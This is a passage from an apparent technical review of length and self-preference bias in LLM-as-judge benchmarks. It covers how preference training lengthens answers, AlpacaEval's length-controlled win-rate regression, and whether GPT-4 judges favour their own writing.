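Two groups tested how much a model can gain from training that selects or rewards length. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in the Alpaca dataset, which has 52,000 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003. The resulting model beat one trained on all 52,000 in direct comparisons, with either GPT-4 or Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

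The gap on AlpacaEval 2 was small, at 3.16% for the longest examples against 2.74% for the full dataset, even though the answers were about three times as long. It was wider for Mistral-7B, at 7.13% against 3.42%. MT-Bench scores also rose for both of these models, but the score for Llama-2-13B fell slightly, from 5.40 to 5.32.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the judges were simply rewarding length. They stopped the Llama model trained on the full dataset from ending an answer before its 150th token, which made its answers about as long as those of the model trained on the longest examples. Both judges still preferred the second model. This test is rather easy to pass, because a model forced to keep writing will probably add filler. A fairer test used Mistral-7B and prompts that controlled length. Both judges again preferred the model trained on the longest examples, although its answers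 averaged 184 tokens and the other model's averaged 197.

Two further results show that win rate didn't depend on length alone. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 1,000 long training answers to improve their style and structure. A Llama-2-7B model trained on the rewritten answers scored 6.00%, nearly double the earlier 3.16%, although its answers were slightly shorter. Zhao and colleagues also raised the limit on answer length for their best Llama-2-7B model. Its answers became 38% longer on average, but its win rate barely changed, from 7.88% to 7.83%.

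For RLHF, the evidence is more troubling. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length in tokens. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens gets the full reward of 1, while answers of 78 or 234 tokens get 0.5. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with this reward and with an ordinary reward model, starting from the same supervised 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They used web questions with human preferences (WebGPT), technical questions ranked by upvotes (Stack Exchange), and dialogues with machine-made preferences (RLCD). The judges were twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The table gives each model's win rate against the supervised model, with average answer length in tokens in brackets.

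| Model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward reproduced three quarters of PPO's gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. A higher win rate after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about what people prefer besides longer answers.

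However, these results don't show that the judges preferred answers only for their length. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length reward wrote answers only 18 tokens longer than the supervised model's and about half as long as ordinary PPO's. Choosing the longest of eight supervised answers increased length without improving the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

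Singhal and colleagues also tested whether PPO had improved answers in ways other than length. If it had, the ordinary reward model's scores should have risen among answers of similar length. They sorted the answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and found that gains within the groups made up 53% of the total gain in reward on Stack Exchange, 27% on RLCD and 2% on WebGPT, where nearly all the gain came from a shift to longer answers.

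RLHF can turn a mild human preference for length into a strong bias toward it. The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question.

A model can still win with shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange preference data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred than shorter ones. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.

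DPO similarly lengthened answers in these experiments, from an average of 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and 59 to 68 on RLCD. Length bias therefore probably inflates the scores of both RLHF and DPO. A hidden-state method could match their raw win rates partly by producing equally long answers.

### Human raters also prefer length

AlpacaEval is meant to predict human preferences, so a judge's preference for longer answers is not an error if people share it. In AlpacaEval's human data, always picking the longer answer matches the majority vote 62.2% of the time. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that length and win rate are strongly correlated in the MT-Bench votes, both for GPT-4 and for people. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval originally had no control for length because human raters had biases similar to the judge's. The maintainers became concerned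 when the leaderboard showed that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

The strongest evidence for this defence comes from Hu and colleagues, who repeated their prompting experiment with 25 human raters. The raters were researchers or professionals in the technology industry who knew about language models. Five of them judged each set of about 100 answers against the AlpacaEval 2 baseline.

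| Answers | Human raters (%) | GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail instead of brevity raised its win rate by 51 points with human raters and by 50 with the judge. For Llama 3 70B, the increase was 40 points with both. The judge's win rates were four to five points higher than the human raters' for all four sets of answers, but the ranking was the same. The large swings in AlpacaEval scores reflect a preference that at least these human raters also have.

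Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare their Llama model trained on the longest examples with the one trained on all of Alpaca. They told the raters not to consider length and collected 425 votes. The model trained on the longest examples won 71.0% of the time. The raters may not have ignored length completely, but the result makes it unlikely that the longer answers won only because of a bias specific to GPT-4.

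*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared people with twelve newer judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Most of the English instructions came from AlpacaEval. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favored length more than people did. In English, the difference was at least 7.5 points.

When asked about overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer at rates within 0.2 points of each other if the lengths differed by less than 25%. If one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. The gap was also larger when they were asked which answer sounded more natural (6.5 points) than when they were asked which better met the request (1.4 points). Mikhailov and colleagues caution that longer answers also have different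 content, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of length. The judges included GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini but neither of the standard AlpacaEval judges.

AlpacaEval 1 probably has many of the pairs with very unequal lengths, where judges and people differ most. Its baseline answers come from text-davinci-003. Alpaca 7B, which learned to imitate that model's answers, writes answers about a quarter as long as those of a 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, according to the leaderboard figures that Zhao and colleagues reproduce. A judge that favors longer answers would tend to raise the score of any model trained to write them, whether the training used DPO, RLHF or hidden states.

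### What this means for RAHF and DPO

Length bias would favor RAHF over DPO only if RAHF's answers were longer, at least on the instructions that determine the ranking. If DPO's answers were longer, the bias would make RAHF's advantage look smaller than it is.

A modest difference in length might be enough to explain RAHF-SCIT's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 1. RAHF-SCIT's win rate corresponds to about 7.0 wins per loss and DPO's to about 5.1, so RAHF-SCIT's odds of winning are 1.36 times as high. In the experiment with word limits, GPT-4 Turbo's odds were 1.86 times as high when its answers were 541 words long as when they were 355. If length had the same effect here, answers about a quarter longer than DPO's would produce RAHF-SCIT's whole lead. This is only a rough estimate, because AlpacaEval 1 has a different judge and baseline. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's gain came from useful content, so a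 lead produced this way wouldn't be entirely due to bias.

There are reasons to expect longer answers from either method. DPO increased answer length in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. RAHF could also increase it, because it learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, then enlarges that contrast fivefold. Hu and colleagues examined 14 preference datasets, including the cleaned version of UltraFeedback used for RAHF, and found that the preferred answers were generally longer. The contrast that RAHF enlarges could therefore include a tendency to write more. But RAHF-Dual's hidden-state stage used only the first 64 tokens of each answer, so that stage didn't directly train the model on where to end a long answer.

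The answer lengths are unpublished, so the only evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues used the same text-generation settings for every method, including a penalty on repetition, but the answers could still differ in length. They also varied the multiplier α, which sets how far RAHF moves the hidden states. RAHF-SCIT's win rate was 70.28% with α at 1, 87.44% at 5 and 67.50% at 10. The rise could come from better content, longer answers or both. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to damage from moving the hidden states too far.

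The human evaluation can't rule out an effect of length either. Raters chose the more "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer and were not told to disregard length. Even knowing each model's average answer length would leave some doubt, because RAHF-SCIT's lead over DPO is only about 30 of the 805 instructions. Testing whether length explains that lead would require the length of each model's answer to every instruction, along with the judge's verdict.

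## Correcting win rates for length by regression

The length of every answer and the judge's verdict on it are enough to estimate how much of a win rate depends on length. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval 2 with a regression, which produces the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

### The regression

The regression adds up three terms and turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function σ. For a tested model and an instruction x,

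probability of a win = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ_x)

The first term, θ, represents the model's identity, meaning the part of its advantage or disadvantage against the baseline model that stays the same across instructions and lengths.

In the length term, d is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's length, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model are associated with length. The tanh function flattens large differences. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two counts as 0.96, so lengthening an answer that is already much longer than the baseline adds little to the term.

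The last term covers the difficulty of the instruction. For example, GPT-4 Turbo may be unusually strong on coding tasks, so most models lose to it there. γ_x measures this difficulty for each instruction, and ψ sets how much it matters for the tested model. The term explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise, but it doesn't correct a bias.

Dubois and colleagues first fixed ψ at 1 and estimated γ_x for all 805 instructions in a joint regression across the leaderboard's more than 120 models. They then held the γ_x values fixed and fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, using only the judge's verdicts on that model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the older scores. They also penalized large coefficients to reduce overfitting.

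To get the corrected score, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × E[σ(θ + ψ × γ_x)]

Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 0.8 and the difficulty term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline answer, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The sum is 0.11, which gives a win probability of 53%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.5, which gives a corrected probability of 38%. If the model's answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline answer, the raw probability would be 25%, but the corrected one would still be 38%.

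The result still behaves like a win rate, because every term changes sign when the two models swap places.

### Length as an unwanted mediator

Dubois and colleagues interpret this calculation causally. The choice of model affects the verdict directly, through the quality of the answers, and indirectly, through their length. Length is a mediator, a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. Holding the length difference at zero blocks the indirect path and leaves an estimate of the direct effect.

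This reading holds only if nothing else affects both length and the verdict, but the amount of useful content affects both. If a model writes more because it explains three causes of a war where the baseline answer explains one, the judge may be rewarding the extra causes. The regression doesn't measure content, so φ absorbs much of that reward, which is then lost when the length term is removed.

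The regression also estimates φ by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter answers to other instructions. If a model happens to write most on the subjects it knows best, its φ will be larger, and the correction will remove some of the advantage it gets from knowledge along with the advantage it gets from length.

### How the corrected scores behave

Asking a model for longer answers raises its LC win rate much less than its raw win rate. When GPT-4 Turbo was prompted for brevity or detail, its raw win rate varied by 41 points, but its LC win rate varied by only about 10, from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested, the spread over the three prompts, relative to the average score, was 25% for the raw win rate and 10% for the LC win rate.

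The improvement is uneven. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 has an LC win rate of 21.6% when asked for brevity and 33.8% when asked for detail, a range of 12.2 points, which is hardly smaller than the 13.8 points for its raw win rate. The open model Mixtral trails it by 6.5 points under the standard prompt but overtakes it when all the models are asked to be brief. This sensitivity to the prompt isn't necessarily a fault, since a brief answer can be worse.

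Correcting for length also raised the scores' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Some well-known models moved a long way on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
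| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | +9 |
| Snorkel Mistral with DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual Mistral with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |

The Snorkel model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus, but after the correction its win rate was 10 points lower than Opus's. Dubois and colleagues note that the biggest losses in rank were among open models with preference training, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the length bias. The developers may not have done so on purpose, because PPO and DPO both lengthen answers.

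### Cutting poor answers short

A developer who knows the formula could try to exploit it by keeping the answers that beat the baseline at about the same length and cutting all the others to a few characters. The short answers lose, φ becomes very large, and the formula predicts that longer answers would have had a high win rate.

Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the LC win rate without any protection was 25.9%. They added a small penalty on φ so that the regression attributes poor results to θ first. The penalty made no noticeable difference to ordinary models' scores and lowered the cheating answers' LC win rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw win rate. Some constant answers that ignore the instruction also score higher after the correction.

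Two simpler corrections had different weaknesses. The first averages a model's win rate on instructions where its answers are longer than the baseline's with its win rate where they are shorter. Truncating poor answers raised this score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the LC win rate. The second divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. Truncation raised this score by only 3.6 points, but it was more sensitive to verbosity prompts. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.96.

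### When the longer answer is better

Hu and colleagues compared both kinds of win rate with the votes of their 25 human raters. Besides concise and detailed answers, they tested a "quality enhancement" prompt that asks for rich detail, relevance and logical order. The results for GPT-4 Turbo's answers were:

| Prompt | Human raters (%) | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
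| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

Across these tests and similar ones with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the raw win rates differed from the human win rates by an average of 3.9 points, and the LC win rates differed by an average of 13.6. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterward is unreliable.

Their comparison is unfair to the LC win rate in one respect. The raters saw the answers at their real lengths, whereas the LC win rate estimates the result at equal lengths, so the two need not match. A fairer test would run the same regression on the human votes. The LC win rate's ranking of the prompts is harder to defend. Human raters preferred the quality-enhancement answers to the detailed ones by 5 points, but the LC win rate puts them 5 points behind.

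The correction can also be too large for very long answers. In the experiment with word limits, GPT-4 Turbo's LC win rate fell from 54.3% at about 700 words to 36.2% at about 900, although its raw win rate dropped only about four points.

An LC win rate is therefore a poor estimate of which of two actual answers people would choose. It is more useful for checking claims of better quality. A method that leads on both raw and LC win rates probably has some advantage besides length, while a lead on the raw win rate alone may come only from longer answers.

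### Lists, headings and other surface features

The correction covers only length. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression could include further terms, for example for the presence of lists. *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports such a style-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries that also uses a model as judge. In one of the paper's four settings, controlling for length lowered DPO's win rate from 58.8% to 55.6%, while controlling for style lowered it to 43.9%. In another setting, neither control made much difference, and all three win rates were between 31% and 32%.

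Preference training can greatly exaggerate a small difference in style. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model went from 5.9 bold headings per answer to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. RAHF also learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, so it could pick up formatting habits in a similar way. A length correction would correct for those habits only to the extent that they made the answers longer.

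### Problems with Chatbot Arena

The correlation of 0.98 with the Arena ranking is useful evidence only to the extent that the ranking is reliable. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the ranking using about two million comparisons of 243 models. They found that a few companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

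Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. The group showed this by entering two identical copies of its own model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Access to Arena data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues trained models on different shares of Arena data and found that raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and some had submitted models to it, as the paper discloses.

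Length control mostly moves proprietary models up, and the practices that Singh and colleagues describe mostly favor proprietary models on the Arena. Part of the rise in correlation could therefore come from both rankings favoring the same models. This part is unlikely to be large, because Dubois and colleagues compared the rankings in early 2024 and the evidence of private testing is from early 2025. Shifts of a few places also have little effect on a rank correlation across 38 models that range from very weak to very strong.

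That wide range is a more serious limitation here, because a ranking can separate GPT-4 from a small Llama model almost perfectly and still be wrong about two versions of the same Llama model, one trained with DPO and the other with a hidden-state method.

### AdapAlpaca: matching the lengths

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which changes the baseline answers instead of adjusting the score. The new baselines are the answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote under the five word limits, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the baseline answer from the same range. Human raters can judge the same pairs, which is impossible with a statistical correction. For GPT-4 Turbo's concise, detailed and quality-enhancement answers, the judge's win rates were within about 1.1 points of the human raters' win rates.

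One test used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of DPO's benefit is due to length. It compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO. DPO lengthened the smallest model's answers from an average of 204 words to 283, and the other two models' answers by a similar amount.

| Model size | Gain from DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (points) | Gain with matched lengths (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 | 3.20 |
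| 13 billion | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 billion | 8.33 | 6.96 |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained. Length inflated the benefit of DPO, but most of it came from something else.

The matching is rough. Answers of 205 and 395 words fall in the same range, while an answer that grows from 190 to 210 words is compared with a new and much longer baseline answer. Baseline answers average 355 words in the 200–400 range and 146 in the range below. DPO lengthens many answers past 200 words, so the test may understate its benefit. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that forcing an answer to a set length can change its quality.

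### Reporting in 2026

Papers on variants of DPO now commonly report both raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses the LC win rate as its primary measure and to choose the settings of the DPO baseline. Chen and colleagues report an LC win rate of 48.3% and a raw win rate of 46.1% for their method, and answers that are shorter on average than DPO's. Qu and colleagues give both win rates in their main table but no answer lengths. On the Llama model, their method has an LC win rate of 22.7%, compared with 19.2% for DPO, and the gap in raw win rates is about the same.

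The choice of measure can determine which method ranks highest. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) lists raw win rate, LC win rate and average length for several methods. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer and needs no reference model. DPOP is Sun's method.

| Model and method | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) | Average length |
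|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 39.49 | 41.84 | 1,909 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 37.65 | 44.01 | 1,763 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPOP | 47.57 | 46.35 | 2,057 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 70.40 | 66.90 | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SimPO | 66.12 | 73.08 | 1,754 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPOP | 73.76 | 78.22 | 1,970 |

On both models, DPO beats SimPO on raw win rate but loses to it on LC win rate. The gaps on Llama are small enough that they could be chance, but those on Gemma are 4.3 and 6.2 points. Similarly, the method in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) leads DPO by 0.8 points with length control and trails it by 2.7 without. Length can therefore change how methods rank as well as raise their scores.

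The size of the correction can't be predicted from average length alone. On Gemma, DPOP's answers are longer on average than DPO's, yet the correction raises DPOP's score by 4.5 points and lowers DPO's by 3.5. The regression uses the length of every answer and a separate φ for each model, so a reader can't reconstruct an LC win rate from a raw win rate and an average length.

The LC win rate also looks more precise than it is. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that AlpacaEval's standard error for it, at most 0.26 points in that study, describes only the fit of the regression and omits the uncertainty from the choice of instructions, which gave the raw win rates a standard error of up to 1.9 points. The paper also warns that the correlation of 0.98 applies to the standard judge and baseline answers. OpenAI has scheduled that judge for shutdown, so new scores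 will increasingly come from other judges, to which the correlation may not apply.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports only raw win rates, without the length correction. Its judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was told not to prefer an answer merely because it was longer. That instruction may help, but readers can't tell how much length still affected the judgments.

### Hidden-state methods with length control

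The most useful example is FPO, the method introduced in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025), first titled *Direct Preference Optimization Using Sparse Feature-Level Constraints*. FPO uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few dozen of which are active at once. FPO keeps a DPO-like loss on the text and adds a term that limits how far the active features drift from those of a reference copy of the model. It is a hybrid because the main training signal still comes from output probabilities.

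Yin and colleagues trained two Gemma 2 models on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 Turbo compare FPO's answers directly with those of each rival. This avoids a weakness of the RAHF study, where the judge never compared the two methods with each other. FPO's win rates were:

| Rival method | 2B raw (%) | 2B LC (%) | 9B raw (%) | 9B LC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 55.1 | 54.7 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
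| DPO | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| TDPO-1 | 54.4 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| TDPO-2 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 49.9 | 50.2 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 50.2 |

TDPO is a pair of DPO variants with a constraint on each token. Length control removed most of FPO's lead over them on the smaller model, but none of its small lead over DPO. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so FPO's largest lead over DPO, 1.7 points, is about one standard error. The paper says that FPO consistently outperforms strong baselines, but the numbers support only the claim that it performs about as well as DPO.

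These results are even weaker evidence about the effect of FPO's hidden-state feature constraint, because FPO also averages over answer length, as SimPO does. SimPO is therefore the closer comparison, and in that comparison the LC win rates are 51.1% and 50.2%. The table doesn't include answer lengths.

Other hidden-state papers compare their methods with DPO without controlling for length. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) edits sparse features while the model writes, without changing its weights. With Llama 3 70B as the AlpacaEval judge, the method scored 19.3% against DPO's 15.8% on Gemma 2 2B, 20.0% against 17.4% on Gemma 2 9B, and 17.8% against 24.6% on Qwen3 8B. On both Gemma models, DPO did worse than the model it started from, so it was a weak baseline. Wedgwood and colleagues say a more thorough search for DPO settings might have improved its results.

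They also report that their method's answers on the Gemma models were slightly shorter than the starting models' answers. This counts against a simple explanation by length, though they add that it doesn't replace length- and style-controlled judging. Style is the greater worry here, because they found that the features their method changes are mostly signals of style and of how a text is organized.

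*Pref-CTRL* (2026) also uses raw win rates, comparing DPO with a method for editing hidden states by how often a judge prefers each model's outputs to human-written responses. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, call their method "DPO-competitive" based on three narrower tasks: answering from supplied evidence, writing with a given sentiment, and summarizing. They used existing DPO models as the baseline, without matching training data or computing power. Results like these may well hold up, but they can't show whether a hidden-state method matches DPO on open-ended requests when responses are equally long.

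### What it would take to rescore RAHF

Calculating an LC win rate for RAHF would require the RAHF, DPO and PPO models' answers to all 805 instructions. Liu and colleagues' paper doesn't include these answers, so they would have to come from the group's files or from retrained models. A single judge would then have to compare all the answers again, unless the original verdicts still exist.

AlpacaEval's software can calculate the score with any set of baseline answers. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports raw and LC win rates against text-davinci-003, the baseline model of AlpacaEval 1. Its supervised model wrote the longest answers, and the correction lowered that model's win rate the most, by 4.6 points.

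For RAHF, though, text-davinci-003 would be a poor baseline, because its answers are probably much shorter than those of the tested models. If nearly every tested answer is two or more standard deviations longer, tanh is close to 1 and the length term is almost constant. The regression then can't separate the effect of length from the quality of the model. The penalty on φ makes the fit attribute most of their combined effect to θ, so the correction would be too small in the cases where length bias matters most.

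DPO's answers would make a better baseline, as in the FPO study, because the length differences would be centered closer to zero and the judge would compare RAHF with DPO directly. Researchers could measure the uncertainty by refitting the regression on many random samples of the instructions. They would also need several training runs per method, since correcting for length doesn't remove random variation between runs.

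If RAHF kept its lead at equal length, length bias probably would not explain it. If the lead disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the regression also removes credit for useful content. Human raters could then compare answers of similar length from the two models without knowing which model wrote each answer.

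## Whether GPT-4 favours its own writing, checked against human labels

GPT-4 may favor text that it wrote or that resembles its own writing. If so, AlpacaEval 2 would penalize every other model, because its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each tested answer with one it wrote itself. The concern is less direct for RAHF, DPO and PPO, because GPT-4 didn't write their answers, though its ratings shaped their training.

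### Better answers or a biased judge

A judge model may prefer its own answers because they are better. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the early comparisons, so a fair judge would also have picked its answers most of the time. To detect bias, researchers have to check whether the judge rates its own answers higher than an independent estimate of their quality.

Zheng and colleagues compared LLM judges' win rates for six models with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The judges also favored some models other than themselves, and the group concluded that it had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased toward their own answers. A controlled experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

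Human labels are expensive, so some researchers use other models as the reference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, combined the choices of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on 500 AlpacaEval instructions into what they call a gold judgment. They define the bias as

bias = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate under the gold judgment

Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, slightly underrated itself when judging its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, but its win rate under the gold judgment was 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0% on the same answers, so comparing the two models' judgments alone would wrongly suggest that Qwen favoured itself. Small models were far more biased. In a separate test, the bias was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter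 version.

Chen and colleagues checked their gold judgment against human raters on 100 instructions. It gave the larger of two Llama models a win rate of 66%, close to the human raters' 63%, and matched the human choice on 74% of individual instructions. This method can't detect a preference that all three judges share but people don't.

### GPT-4 and the voters of Chatbot Arena

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the bias directly against human votes. They used 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues, each with two models' answers and a user's vote, and had eight of the models judge pairs that included their own answers. Their measure is

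bias = P(judge picks its own answer | the voter picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | the voter picked that one)

A value of 0 means the judge agrees with voters equally often in both situations, and a value of 1 means it always picks its own answer. The measure comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where "equal opportunity" requires a classifier to identify deserving cases equally often in every group.

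GPT-4 had the highest value of the eight judges, at 0.520. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time (1,852 of 1,960 pairs). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time (118 of 278). In one pair where GPT-4 and the voter disagreed, a user had asked for a list of blue items. The voter preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that as a language model it couldn't see the user's surroundings.

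The value of 0.520 greatly overstates the effect on a win rate, because GPT-4's disagreements with the voters mostly cancel out. Against the voter's choice, GPT-4 picked its own answer 160 times and the other model's answer 108 times. Over all 2,238 pairs, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate of 89.9%, only 2.3 points above the 87.6% the voters gave it.

Even a fair judge can get a high value on this measure if its answers usually win. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and the voters and the judge each get 10% of pairs wrong, independently. The judge will agree with 89% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 50% of the votes against it, because half of the votes against it are mistakes. Its measured bias would be 0.39, even though the judge and the voters both give GPT-4 an 82% win rate. This probably accounts for a good part of GPT-4's value. It doesn't explain all of it, since GPT-3.5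 Turbo was also one of the stronger models and its value was close to zero.

### Familiar text or recognized text

Wataoka and colleagues suspect that judges prefer text they find predictable. They tested this with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive word of a text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model. Most of the six open models they tested preferred answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. Four of the six also chose low-perplexity answers about equally often whether or not they had written them.

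On this account, a judge would favor familiar writing whichever model produced it, including a model that had learned from the judge's ratings. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they didn't test the explanation on the judge with the highest bias value.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model each summarized news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summary from another model's or a person's 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose in proportion.

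In a further test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one of the two news datasets, but the swap had no clear effect on the other. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench don't show the judge which model wrote an answer, so a name can't influence their results.

Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries, so they inferred bias from pairs of judges that contradicted each other. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to Llama's 70% of the time, and Llama prefers its own to GPT-4's 50% of the time, the rates add up to more than 100%, so at least one judge must be wrong, but we can't tell which. The researchers also caution that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A preference for predictable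 text may not even be a separate explanation, because a model could recognize its own text by how predictable it is.

### Results for newer judges

More recent studies find that self-preference varies widely, and that models sometimes favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored all the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

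Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favored its own answers most, at +30.7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored them least, at −22.9. The 20 included no GPT models because GPT-5 had scored the answers.

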